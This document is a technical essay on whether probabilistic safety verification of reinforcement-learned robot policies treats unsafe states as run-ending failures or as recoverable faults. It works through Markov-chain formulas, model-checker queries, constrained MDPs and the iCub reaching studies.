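# Unsafe states as failures or as faults in the safety verification of learned policies

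## Learned policies, unsafe states and the two modelling choices

A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state of a machine and its surroundings. In reinforcement learning, a computer learns this rule by trial and error, often as a neural network that nobody can check by reading it. To verify the policy's safety before the machine goes into use, engineers therefore mark the states they want the machine to avoid as unsafe and calculate the probability that it enters one of them.

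An engineer might mark contact with an obstacle as unsafe for a robot arm that has learned to reach for a cup beside it. If the arm touches the obstacle, she can end the model there and count a failure, whatever the arm might have done next (the halting model). Or she can let the model continue (the continuing model), in which case the arm may draw back and pick up the cup, or may keep pushing until something breaks.

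*Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement* studies nearly this case on a real robot, the humanoid iCub, which learns to reach for objects close to obstacles. The goal is a reasonably low probability of collision. *Verification and repair of control policies for safe reinforcement learning* (Tacchella, 2017) has a slightly different aim, to bound the risk that a trained agent damages itself or its environment. A collision does not always cause damage, since an arm can brush against a foam block without harming anything. Engineers mark collisions because they are easy to define and detect. The modelling choice is about how to relate those collisions to the harm that engineers want to prevent.

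### From a policy to a Markov chain

The arm has two layers. The learned policy chooses among a few moves, such as going straight for the cup or taking a detour round the obstacle, and low-level controllers turn the chosen move into motor commands. Pathak, Pulina and colleagues (2013), in *Hierarchical Abstraction for Verifiable Learning*, describe this arrangement on the iCub, where engineers wrote the motion control by hand, modelled on human arm movements, and learning took place over the discrete moves. They did this partly to limit computation, because dividing a continuous space of positions into very fine cells produces a huge number of cells, whereas a short list of moves and situations stays small enough to analyse. The lower layer matters here because the probabilities already include its behaviour. A controller that cuts the motor force on contact changes what is likely to follow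 a touch, even if the policy stays the same.

A Markov decision process describes a system mathematically before its policy is fixed. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action in each state, a probability for every possible next state. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) uses the example of a robot on a grid of six squares. In one square, the robot can choose to go east, and it then moves with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4. We cannot yet say where the robot will probably be in ten steps, because that depends on which actions it chooses.

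A fixed policy supplies the missing choices. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and δ(s, a)(s′) for the probability that this action leads to state s′. The overall probability of moving from s to s′ is then

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · δ(s, a)(s′).

In an example with invented numbers, the arm's direct move from the state "reaching" secures the cup with probability 0.40, touches the obstacle with probability 0.08 and leaves the arm still reaching with probability 0.52. For the detour, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.88. If the policy picks each move half the time, the averages are 0.25 for securing the cup, 0.05 for touching the obstacle and 0.70 for still reaching. Averaging over the actions leaves a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each to the next. An engineer can write it as a table with one row per state,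 where each row adds up to 1.

That step depends on two conditions. First, the policy must depend only on the current state. If it also uses, say, the number of times the arm has touched the obstacle, the engineer has to include that count in the state. Second, the states must separate the situations that matter. If a single "touching" state covers both a light brush and a hard blow, its one row of probabilities averages over the two and may describe neither well.

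An episode is one run of the agent from a start state to an end condition, such as the cup being in the gripper. In the table, an end condition becomes an absorbing state, which the chain never leaves. Its row has a 1 in its own column and zeros everywhere else.

### Writing down the requirement

Given the table, probabilistic model checking is the automated calculation of the probability that a stated property holds. The usual safety requirement looks like this:

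P≤p [ F≤k unsafe ]

In the formula, "unsafe" is a label that the engineer has attached to certain states. A run satisfies F≤k unsafe if it reaches a state with that label within k steps, and the whole formula holds if the probability of such runs is at most p. For the arm, starting from "reaching", the probability of a touch within two steps is 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.085, which meets a limit of 0.1. Within three steps, the probability rises to 0.1095, which exceeds the limit. The choice of k is therefore part of the safety claim.

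Replacing the probability limit with a question mark, P=? [ F≤k unsafe ], gives the probability itself. Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021), in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, note that this number is often more useful than a yes or no, because it shows the margin and provides a baseline for later versions of a system. With a step limit, the calculation takes a finite number of passes over the table, and the answer is exact for that table, up to rounding. If the 0.05 in the arm's first row is a guess, every result that depends on it is also a guess.

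Whether a run satisfies F≤k unsafe does not depend on anything that happens after it first reaches an unsafe state. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also show how to state a requirement that does depend on later events, namely that the expected number of times their robot enters a hazard square in its first 20 steps is at most 1.5. This requirement makes sense only if the robot can leave the hazard and return. (Their counter adds 1 for every step the robot spends on the square, so one long stay counts like several short visits.) The same model can serve both kinds of query, so an engineer can adopt the halting view through her choice of property to check.

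### Fault, error and failure

"Failure" and "fault" have standard definitions in computer engineering, which the two modelling choices follow a little loosely. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. With the arm, a smear on the camera lens could be the fault, a wrong estimate of the obstacle's position the error, and the collision the failure.

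On that reading the touch is a failure, and the halting model fits the vocabulary better. The touch can be called a fault if we move the boundary of the system. Avižienis and colleagues point out that the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it. If the policy is treated as a component whose job is to choose moves that keep the arm clear of the obstacle, a touch is the policy's failure. For the whole robot, which also has low-level controllers and perhaps time to draw back, the same touch is a fault that it may survive. Their taxonomy also includes coverage, one form of which is the probability that a protective technique works, given that a fault or error has occurred. This is close to the recovery probability, which is the probability that an agent in an unsafe state returns to safe operation before damage occurs.

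The term "fault" fits unsafe states imperfectly, because a fault is a cause and an arm resting against an obstacle is a condition. The nearest term for a condition that may lead to something worse is "error". *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, by Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, applies the same definitions to robots and describes recovery as turning a state that contains errors into one from which the system can operate again. In rollback, one form of recovery, the system returns to a state it saved before it detected the error. An arm that retraces its path to an earlier pose does something similar, but it cannot restore its surroundings, such as a fallen cup, as exactly as a computer can restore its memory.

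"Failure" is also an imperfect fit, because the halting model uses the term more strictly than this taxonomy does. In the taxonomy, an outage follows a failure and service may then be restored, whereas the halting model treats the failure as the last event worth modelling. The taxonomy does include halt failures, in which the system's activity stops, but an arm that touches an obstacle has not necessarily stopped moving when the calculation stops. These definitions also take safety to mean the absence of catastrophic consequences, so an arm that brushes the obstacle and backs off has not been unsafe by that standard. "Fault" is still a serviceable name for an unsafe state from which the run continues, provided readers don't interpret the term too strictly.

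A bigger practical problem is that papers on verifying learned policies use "fault" for two other things. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) use it for an error in carrying out the policy's chosen action, which with some probability does not happen, or "sticks" and happens twice. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues (2026) use it for a single bad decision, made in a state where safety was still achievable, that has at least one possible outcome from which no policy can guarantee safety. One accident could involve all the meanings. For example, the policy decides on a direct reach when the arm is already too close, a motor misses a command to slow down, and the arm hits the obstacle. Both papers take the halting view of the bad outcome itself, so the word "fault" in a title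 does not indicate that the model follows the agent beyond that outcome.

"Unsafe" also needs care, because it has two meanings here. Cascioli and colleagues separate failed states, in which a car has already crashed, from the wider set of unsafe states, which includes a car moving too fast to brake. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) likewise defines a state as unsafe if no policy can guarantee avoiding the fail states from there. Under this definition, an arm swinging too fast to stop is unsafe before it touches anything, and identifying such a state takes a calculation. In the robot-arm example, an unsafe state is simply one that the engineer has marked as unsafe.

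### One table, two versions

Since the words are so unreliable, it is safer to define the two models by what the engineer does to the transition table. In the halting model she replaces the row of the unsafe state with a self-loop, which makes the state absorbing. In the continuing model she keeps that row and adds a damage state, an irreversible harmful outcome that is distinct from the unsafe state itself. All other rows stay as they were. For the arm, again with invented numbers:

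| Current state | Reaching | Touching | Holding cup | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching (both models) | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Touching, halting model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Touching, continuing model | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Holding cup (both models) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Damage (continuing model only) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the continuing version the arm leaves the touching state after one step, so its recovery probability is 0.90. If contact could last for several steps, the touching row would also have an entry in the touching column. The probability of a first touch is the same in both versions because they share the same reaching row.

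The two absorbing states, touching in the halting model and damage in the continuing model, look alike in the table but are absorbing for different reasons. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), which deals with agents that nobody resets between attempts, defines an absorbing state physically, as one from which no sequence of allowed actions can return the system to where it started. A snapped gripper finger meets this definition, but a touch does not, and its row has a self-loop only because the engineer chose to put one there. For some systems this choice loses little realism, because the marked event is hard to undo. *SafetyDrift* (2026), which models software agents with a chain of five risk states, makes its violation state absorbing. How realistic that is depends on the violation, since an agent cannot unsend a confidential file but can often restore a setting that it should not have changed.

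Halting can also come from the specification, without any change to the robot's table of movements. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a robot on a grid has to reach a safe final square and avoid unsafe ones. An automaton tracks the task and enters a trap state when the robot enters an unsafe square. The robot can still move after that, but it can no longer earn positive reward. For the task, the run is over, which an engineer could not tell from the table of movements alone. In one example, the optimal policy avoids the shortest route, which has a 0.2 probability of visiting an unsafe square.

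Researchers do not always say which of the two models they are using. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a set of "failure states, representing unsafe states", so it has no separate category for entering an unsafe state and recovering. Dong and colleagues also use the word "failure", for a wheeled robot that comes too close to obstacles, but their model continues after such a failure. They grade the robot's states by distance, with negligible risk at three metres or more and several levels of "benign failure" at closer range, and they reserve a separate catastrophic state for a breakdown from which the robot cannot recover.

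Each model has practical advantages. The halting model needs no information about what follows contact, such as the physics of collisions or a record of what the policy does next. It also keeps the chain simpler. Pathak and colleagues mention a method that uses the list of paths to unsafe states to make a policy safer, but it needs assumptions such as the absence of loops in the chain. A continuing model that sends the arm from touching back to reaching contains a loop.

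Dong and colleagues argue for continuing because a policy that recovers quickly from an unsafe state is better than one that recovers slowly. No calculation can show that difference once the engineer has deleted the row of transitions out of the unsafe state. If she keeps the row, though, she has to estimate its probabilities. Dong and colleagues do so by counting transitions in sampled runs, which works well for common transitions and much less well for rare ones. In a thousand steps of reaching, the arm in the table would touch the obstacle about fifty times and come to damage about five times. The probability of damage after a touch, which is the number the continuing model is needed for, would then depend on those five events.

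## What probability theory says about the two choices

The probabilities in the arm's touching row affect the probability of damage and the average number of touches, but not the probability of a first touch. One policy can be less likely than another to make a first touch but more likely to cause damage.

### First entry

The first-entry probability, the probability that a run enters an unsafe state at least once, is the same in the halting and continuing models, whatever their size and with or without a step limit. If an engineer simulates a system twice from the same start, once with each model, and uses the same random numbers, the two runs are identical until they enter an unsafe state, so if one run enters an unsafe state, the other does too, at the same step.

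We call this probability h for the arm. In the next step, the arm touches the obstacle with probability 0.05 and is still reaching with probability 0.70. If it is still reaching, the probability that it eventually touches the obstacle is again h. So h = 0.05 + 0.70h, which gives h = 1/6, or about 0.167. The probability of a touch within k steps rises towards h as k grows.

The value of h would also be 1/6 if the policy always chose the direct move (0.08/0.48) or always chose the detour (0.02/0.12). A step limit can make a slow policy look safe. The detour has a lower probability of a touch within three steps (0.053, against 0.143 for the direct move) only because it is slower to reach any outcome, including securing the cup.

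The equality holds for a fixed policy in a fixed environment. If the engineer trains one policy on runs that end at a touch and another on runs that continue after one, the two policies may behave differently before any touch.

### Damage and repeated visits

In the continuing model, a run can contain several attempts. An attempt begins at the start state and ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters an unsafe state. Let q be the probability that an attempt ends in an unsafe state, and let r be the recovery probability. For now, assume that recovery returns the agent to the start state and that failure to recover leads to damage.

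Write D for the probability that the run ends in damage. The agent first has to enter an unsafe state, which happens with probability q. It then comes to damage with probability 1 − r, or it recovers with probability r and is back where it began, with the same probability D ahead of it:

D = q[(1 − r) + rD], so D = q(1 − r)/(1 − qr).

The expected number of unsafe visits, V, follows in the same way. An entry counts as one visit, and a recovery adds another V on average:

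V = q(1 + rV), so V = q/(1 − qr).

With q = 0.10 and r = 0.9, the probability of failure in the halting model is 10%. In the continuing model, the probability of damage is 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%, and the expected number of visits to the unsafe state, V, is 0.10/0.91, or 0.11. V is slightly larger than q because 0.9% of runs enter the unsafe state more than once. The probability of completing the task is 90% in the halting model and 98.9% in the continuing model.

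D is never larger than q, because a run that ends in damage must first have entered an unsafe state. If the engineer applies the same limit to both numbers, say 5%, every policy that passes on first entry also passes on damage, so the two models can disagree only about policies that the halting model rejects. This all assumes that she has marked as unsafe every state from which damage can follow. If a motor can burn out during an ordinary reach, damage may be more likely than a touch.

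For chains with more states, the same reasoning leads to a system of equations with a standard solution. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains*, which comes from Grinstead and Snell's probability textbook, separates the absorbing states from the transient ones, which are all the rest. The matrix Q holds the probabilities of moving between transient states, and R holds the probabilities of moving from a transient state to an absorbing one. The fundamental matrix is

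N = (I − Q)⁻¹ = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + …

Each entry of Qⁿ is the probability of being in a given transient state after n steps. Summing Qⁿ over all n gives N, whose entries are the average number of steps a run spends in each transient state. The product B = NR gives the probability of ending in each absorbing state.

In the continuing version of the arm's table, reaching and touching are the transient states, and Q has the rows (0.70, 0.05) and (0.90, 0). Inverting I − Q shows that, on average, a run starting in "reaching" spends 3.92 steps there and touches the obstacle 0.196 times. Each touch leads to damage with probability 0.10, so the damage probability is 0.0196, or about 2%. The short formula gives the same answer with q = 1/6 and r = 0.9. In the halting version, touching is an absorbing state, so Q shrinks to the single number 0.70. The average time spent reaching falls to 3.33 steps,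 and multiplying this by the 0.05 probability of touching at each step again gives the first-entry probability of 1/6.

### Two policies in reverse order

Policy A enters an unsafe state in 10% of attempts and recovers half the time. Policy B enters one in 20% of attempts but recovers 95% of the time. The table also includes a walking robot, discussed below, and the example with q = 0.10 and r = 0.9.

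| Case | q | r | First entry | Damage | Expected visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10% | 1.1% | 0.110 |
| Policy A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 10% | 5.3% | 0.105 |
| Policy B | 0.20 | 0.95 | 20% | 1.2% | 0.247 |
| Walking robot | 0.20 | 0.70 | 20% | 7.0% | 0.233 |

A does better under the halting model, failing in 10% of runs against 20% for B, but worse under the continuing model, where damage occurs in 5.3% of runs with A and 1.2% with B. If the engineer allows first entry in at most 15% of runs, she accepts A and rejects B. If she instead allows damage in at most 2% of runs, she accepts B and rejects A.

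The formula for D is easier to interpret in terms of odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

D/(1 − D) = (1 − r) × q/(1 − q).

The odds of damage are the odds of entry multiplied by the probability of failing to recover. Two policies with the same r therefore rank the same in both models, unless r is 1, in which case neither ever comes to damage. To reverse the order, the policy that enters more often has to recover better. A's odds of entry are 1/9 and B's are 1/4, so B's probability of failing to recover must be less than 4/9 of A's. If A recovers 50% of the time, B breaks even at a recovery probability of about 0.78. The engineer can therefore prefer B on damage without knowing its exact recovery probability, as long as she is confident that it is above 78% and that A's is no better than 50%.

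Stating the damage probability D itself requires a more precise estimate of the recovery probability r. With q = 0.10, D is 2.2% when r is 0.80, 1.1% when r is 0.90 and 0.55% when r is 0.95. D is nearly proportional to 1 − r, and when recovery is likely, a small relative error in r produces a large relative error in 1 − r.

Expected visits rank A above B, as first entry does, so an engineer who uses this measure can adopt the continuing model and still get the halting model's ranking. Awkwardly, V rises as recovery improves. With q = 0.5, a policy that breaks the gripper at every touch averages half a touch per run, while a policy that always recovers averages one, because its runs last long enough for more touches. A limit on visits alone would favour the policy that breaks the gripper. The effect is minor when q is small, as the table shows for A and the first example, but it is a good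 reason to calculate damage as well.

### Hazards after the first one

The halting model can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a walking robot brushes against a door frame with probability 0.2 per attempt, and the engineer has marked this contact as unsafe. After a contact, the robot falls with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to its start. The probability of a fall is 0.2 × 0.3/(1 − 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.06/0.86, or 7.0%. The halting model contains no falls because it ends the run at the contact.

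The halting model's 20% for contact is still correct, and it is larger than the continuing model's 7.0% for falls. An engineer who treats every contact as seriously as a fall will therefore not underestimate the danger. She may underestimate it if she sets separate limits, such as 25% of runs for contact, because it is light, and 1% for falls. The robot meets both limits in the halting model, but its rate of falls in the continuing model is seven times the limit.

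The same thing happens when a second hazard is unrelated to the severity of the first. Suppose the robot reaches the edge of a staircase without any earlier contact in 2% of runs. Another 20% of runs include a contact, after which the robot always recovers but has a poor estimate of its position. In a fifth of those runs, it then reaches the edge. A model that continues after contact gives the true probability of reaching the edge, 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 6%, while a model that halts at contact gives 2%. Both models give a 22% probability that a run involves at least one of the hazards.

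Halting the model at contact changes the property being checked. The PRISM model checker's manual, *Property Specification*, defines an "until" property, a U b, which is true of a run if b holds at some point and a holds at every point before it. The probability of F fall (the robot eventually falls) in the halted model equals the probability of ¬contact U fall (the robot falls without any earlier contact) in the full model. That is a legitimate question, but probably not the one the engineer had in mind. For the task itself, though, she may want this kind of property. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use ¬hazard U goal to find the highest probability of their grid robot reaching its goal while avoiding the hazard square. In the first example in the table, the corresponding probability is 90%, compared with 98.9% for F goal.

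### Limits on visits and limits on entry

Up to here the policy has been fixed. When an engineer searches for the best policy that satisfies a safety limit, the usual formulation is a constrained Markov decision process. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a Markov decision process with two costs. The policy has to minimise the expected total of an ordinary cost c, such as time, while keeping the expected total of a safety cost d within a limit d₀:

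minimise E[Σ c(xₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ d(xₜ)] ≤ d₀.

Much of the later work on safe learning cites Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) for the theory. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay and high throughput. A safety limit is a natural addition to these objectives.

If d is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, the constraint limits the expected number of unsafe visits. Chow and colleagues prove that this limit also applies to the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state. Every run that enters an unsafe state makes at least one unsafe visit, so the average number of visits per run is at least the proportion of runs that enter one. For example, a policy with at most 0.05 expected visits enters an unsafe state in at most 5% of runs.

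A policy can have a low first-entry probability q and still have a high expected number of entries V. For example, an arm might touch the obstacle in only 5% of runs but stay so close to it after recovering that it touches again with probability 0.95 each time. Those runs average 20 touches each, so the average over all runs is one touch, which is 20 times q. If recovery instead returns the agent to its start, V is at most q/(1 − q), or 0.053 when q is 0.05, so the gap between V and q stays small.

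A limit on the average proportion of time in unsafe states allows an even wider range of first-entry probabilities. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) averages the probability of being safe at each step over all the steps, and points out that a high average is necessary but not sufficient for staying safe throughout. If the average is 95% over 100 steps, 5% of runs might be unsafe the whole time and the rest never, which makes the first-entry probability 5%. Or every run might contain five unsafe steps, which makes it 100%.

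To get a guarantee from such an average, the engineer has to make the requirement much stricter. According to *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an average of at least 1 − δ/(T + 1) over T + 1 steps ensures that a run stays safe at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the policy must be safe in 99.995% of steps on average. This allows an average of only 0.05 unsafe steps per run, so at most 5% of runs can contain one. But it also excludes some policies that meet the 5% target and stay unsafe for longer in the few runs that fail.

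*Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* (Geibel, 2006) discusses a more general problem, which limits the probability that a run's total cost is too high. Its example is a battery-powered robot, which should almost never run out of power, whatever it uses on average. By the Markov inequality, keeping the average cost low enough guarantees that such a limit is met. If at most 5% of runs may have four or more touches, it is enough to keep the average at or below 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 touches per run. This condition is stricter than necessary, since it rejects a policy that touches the obstacle exactly once in every run, even though that policy never reaches four touches.

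When a run halts at its first unsafe state, counting unsafe visits is the same as counting unsafe runs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) assume that the agent can never return from an unsafe state, such as a two-legged robot having fallen. They split the unsafe region into an entry state, which the agent passes through once at a cost of 1, and a final state, where it stays at no further cost. Each run incurs the cost at most once, so the expected total cost equals the probability of entering the unsafe region. The damage state in the continuing model can also be entered only once, because nothing leaves it. An engineer can therefore write a limit on the probability of damage as an ordinary constraint on expected cost by assigning a cost of 1 to the step into damage.

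Chow and colleagues obtain the same equality without stopping the agent. They add a flag to each state, which starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 once the agent has visited a hazardous state, and they multiply the safety cost by the flag. Later visits then add no safety cost, although the agent keeps moving as it really would. The flag doubles the number of states, but it lets the engineer limit both first entry and damage in a single model without choosing between halting and continuing.

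Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also stress that a limit on probability is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost, though with a suitable cost the second can imply the first. Their constraint applies to a function of the whole run, which can be a sum of costs or a record of whether the robot stayed in the safe set throughout.

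Many learning methods also discount costs, multiplying a cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a touch at step 100 counts 0.37 times as much as one at the start, and a limit on the discounted total no longer directly limits the first-entry probability. Wagener and colleagues interpret their discounted constraint as a weighted average, over time horizons, of the probability that the agent has stayed safe up to each horizon. This average is a reasonable target, but it is not the probability of staying safe for a complete run.

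Some methods do not use an expectation. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a constraint that the total safety cost stay within its threshold with probability 1. If we ignore the discount factor in the survey's formula and set the threshold at two visits, the first example in the table violates this constraint, because 0.08% of its runs have three or more visits. Every policy with positive q and r in the return-to-start model also violates it, however small q is. Such a constraint suits systems that can completely prevent further visits, for instance by shutting down after the second.

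The constraint determines which policy a search will find. If A and B are equally fast and are the only candidates, the 15% limit on first entry selects A and the 2% limit on damage selects B. Geibel notes that the best policy may have to randomise. If a fast policy enters an unsafe state in 20% of runs and a slow one in 5%, using the fast one for a third of the runs meets a 10% limit exactly, but those runs still carry a 20% risk. In Geibel's tests on randomly generated problems, the computed policies seldom randomised.

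### Queries and infinite answers

Model checkers have standard queries for these quantities. Besides P, PRISM's notation has R for an expected reward (which can also be a cost or a count) and S for a steady-state probability, the long-run probability of being in a state.

| Quantity | Absorbing-chain theory | PRISM query |
|---|---|---|
| First-entry probability | Entry of B, with the unsafe state absorbing | P=? [ F "unsafe" ] |
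| Damage probability | Entry of B, with damage absorbing | P=? [ F "damage" ] |
| Expected unsafe visits | Entry of N | R{"visits"}=? [ C ] |
| Long-run fraction of time unsafe | Outside the theory, as nothing is absorbing | S=? [ "unsafe" ] |

The query for the expected number of touches before the arm reaches its goal, R{"visits"}=? [ F "goal" ], returns infinity, although the average is only 0.11. PRISM defines such a reward as infinite if the probability of reaching the target is less than 1, and here the arm has a 1.1% chance of damage. Using the total reward, C, or making the target "goal or damage" avoids this problem.

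The total reward is infinite if a run can stay forever in a state with a positive reward. If an engineer makes the touching state absorbing and leaves a reward of 1 on it, the model counts a new touch at every step, so the total number of touches is infinite. The two-part unsafe region that Wagener and colleagues use avoids this because only its entry state has a cost.

The model checker Storm also accepts conditional queries, as its *Properties* explains. The query P=? [ F "damage" || F "unsafe" ] gives the probability of damage among runs that enter an unsafe state. In the first example this probability is 11.0%, a little more than 1 − r, because a run that recovers may enter the unsafe state again.

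### Robots that keep running

A delivery robot that works all day has no goal state that permanently ends its run. If it touches something in 10% of its deliveries, the probability of at least one touch in 50 deliveries is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. As the period grows, the first-entry probability approaches 1 for every policy with a positive probability q of a touch per delivery, so it can't distinguish good policies from bad ones. The expected number of visits also grows without limit.

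The engineer can instead use the long-run fraction of time spent in unsafe states. Suppose a slow robot comes too close to people in 1% of its normal steps and, once too close, moves away with probability 0.2 per step. Entries and exits balance in the long run, so the fraction of time spent too close, f, satisfies (1 − f) × 0.01 = f × 0.2, which gives 4.8%. For a quick robot that comes too close in 2% of its normal steps but moves away with probability 0.8, f is 2.4%. The quick robot enters the unsafe state about twice as often as the slow one but spends about half as much time there. In the halting model, the steady-state query returns 100% for both, because each robot eventually enters the unsafe state and the model keeps it there.

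This measure, which Storm calls the long-run average, can also serve as a constraint during learning. *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2023) presents algorithms that earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average of each cost over time below a threshold.

The matrix N no longer exists for a chain with no absorbing state, because the powers of the transition matrix do not shrink to zero. Princeton LIPS's *The Fundamental Matrix of a Finite Markov Chain* gives a modified version that subtracts the long-run probabilities first. This version yields the average time to reach one state from another, a sensible replacement for the first-entry probability when a robot keeps running. The slow robot takes 100 normal steps on average to come too close and the quick one takes 50, so the slow robot does better on this measure.

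A long-run fraction makes sense only if the robot can keep running. If damage is possible and permanent, the robot eventually ends up damaged and the long-run fraction of time in the ordinary unsafe state is zero, which is no reason to call it safe. The engineer can either add a repair step that returns the damaged robot to work or calculate the average time until damage. With q = 0.10, r = 0.9, and a new delivery after each success, the first touch comes on average in the 10th delivery and damage in the 91st.

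### What the formulas assume

An agent that recovers from an unsafe state need not return to its start. In an example from LibreTexts, a man wanders at random between street corners 0 to 4 and stops when he reaches home at 0 or a bar at 4. Suppose the bar is the goal, home is damage, corner 1 is unsafe, and he starts at corner 3. He reaches corner 1 before the bar with probability q = 1/3, and leaves it in the safe direction with probability r = 1/2. The short formula gives a 20% chance of damage, but the correct figure is 25%. The formula is wrong here because he recovers to corner 2, which is closer to the unsafe corner than his start at corner 3.

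To correct it, let q′ be the probability of entering an unsafe state again after a recovery. Then

D = q(1 − r)/(1 − q′r) and V = q/(1 − q′r).

For the man, q′ is 2/3 and the formula gives 25%. For q = 0.10 and r = 0.9, the damage probability is 1% if the agent never re-enters the unsafe state after recovering, and 1.8% if it re-enters after half of its recoveries. If it re-enters after every recovery, the probability is 10%, because damage then eventually follows any first entry. An arm that draws back only a centimetre may recover nearly every time and still have a damage probability close to its first-entry probability.

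The recovery probability also depends on how the agent enters the unsafe state, most obviously on its speed. Suppose 8% of attempts end in a slow touch, with a recovery probability of 0.99, and 2% end in a fast one, with a recovery probability of 0.54. The average r is then 0.9. As long as the policy stays the same, using this average gives the correct damage probability of 1.1%, because every recovery in this model leads back to the same start.

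Now an engineer retrains the policy, and slow touches fall to 2% while fast ones rise to 6%. The probability of first entry falls from 10% to 8%. If she reuses r = 0.9, she calculates that the damage probability also falls, from 1.1% to 0.9%. It actually rises to 2.9%, because the average recovery probability has dropped to 0.65. The change therefore looks like an improvement under both the halting model and the continuing model with an outdated r, even though it nearly triples the damage probability. The policy that reaches the unsafe state usually also chooses the moves that follow, so r depends on the policy, the low-level controllers and the surroundings together. An engineer who has measured r for one policy cannot assume it holds for another.

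Wear breaks the assumption that every recovery is equally likely. Suppose the recovery probability is 0.9 at the first touch, 0.6 at the second, 0.3 at the third and zero at the fourth. Within a single run, the damage probability rises only from 1.1% to 1.4%, because few runs have a second touch. If nobody repairs the robot between runs, wear carries over, and damage comes on average in the 24th run instead of the 91st. An engineer who verifies each run with a new robot would miss this effect.

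She can include wear by adding the number of earlier touches to the state, with a separate recovery probability for each count. The calculation remains exact, but the table grows, and some of its new rows describe situations that rarely occur in tests. Geibel tried a related extension that adds the cost so far to the state. It performed much worse in his experiments than the simpler methods, which he attributes to the much larger state space and the errors from dividing the cost into intervals. But he was training policies, and a model checker with a known table can handle the extra states more easily.

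## Formal verification that stops at the first unsafe state

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, a paper that first appeared in 2005, built the halting model into their definition of risk. They call the states an agent should avoid error states and treat them as terminal, so the agent's control ends when it enters one. The risk of a policy from a starting state x is

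ρ(x) = P(xᵢ is an error state for some i ≥ 0 | x₀ = x),

which is the first-entry probability. To let an ordinary learning algorithm estimate it, they charge a cost of 1 when the agent moves from an error state to an extra final state, so the expected total cost equals the risk, as it does with the two-part unsafe region of Wagener and colleagues.

Geibel and Wysotzki use the example of a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. An engineer could discourage explosions by giving the learning algorithm a large negative reward for each one. Geibel and Wysotzki object that this leaves the probability of an explosion unknown, and that it seems inappropriate to weigh an explosion against the plant's yield when people could die. They instead seek the policy with the highest reward among those whose risk is below a limit. Their algorithm first minimises risk alone,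 then gradually increases the weight on reward until the risk from some state exceeds the limit.

They tested it on a six-by-six grid where the 11 squares along two edges were error states. One goal was close to them and the other was in the far corner, and each move went in a wrong direction with probability 0.21. With a risk limit of 0.13, the policy with the highest reward exceeded the limit from two squares, while the algorithm's final policy met it from all 25 squares that were not error states. Minimizing risk lowered the average value only slightly, from 0.46 for the policy with the highest reward to 0.442 for the policy with the lowest possible risk.

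The paper's main application is a tank that feeds a distillation column, where the liquid level and the concentrations of two substances have to stay within set ranges. An explosion would end the plant's run, but a tank whose level is slightly too high keeps working, so Geibel and Wysotzki describe the process as "artificially terminated" at the first violation. Their justification is that the requirement limits the probability that a run contains any violation, so further violations in the same run can't make the result worse. The reasoning is correct, but it moves the modelling choice into the requirement, which treats a tank that is a centimetre too full for one minute the same as a tank that floods the plant.

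### The iCub studies

An algorithm that aims for low risk may still produce a policy that exceeds the risk limit. *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots?* (2014) argues that learning with several objectives does not by itself make a robot's behaviour safe everywhere, and that learning methods designed for safety yield deterministic policies, which are less flexible in practice. It proposes instead to check the finished policy with probabilistic model checking and repair it automatically. In their workshop paper on the iCub, Pathak and colleagues add that a learned policy chooses its moves with some randomness, and that tuning the rewards lowers the probability of an unsafe choice only up to a point.

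In *Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement*, the iCub robot learned in a simulator to reach past obstacles, because trial and error on the real robot could have damaged it. After the learning has finished, a model checker tests the Markov chain that results from the policy and the hand-written motion layer. The engineer writes a limit on the collision probability in PCTL, the logic of formulas such as P≤p [ F≤k unsafe ], and the model checker calculates whether the chain meets it.

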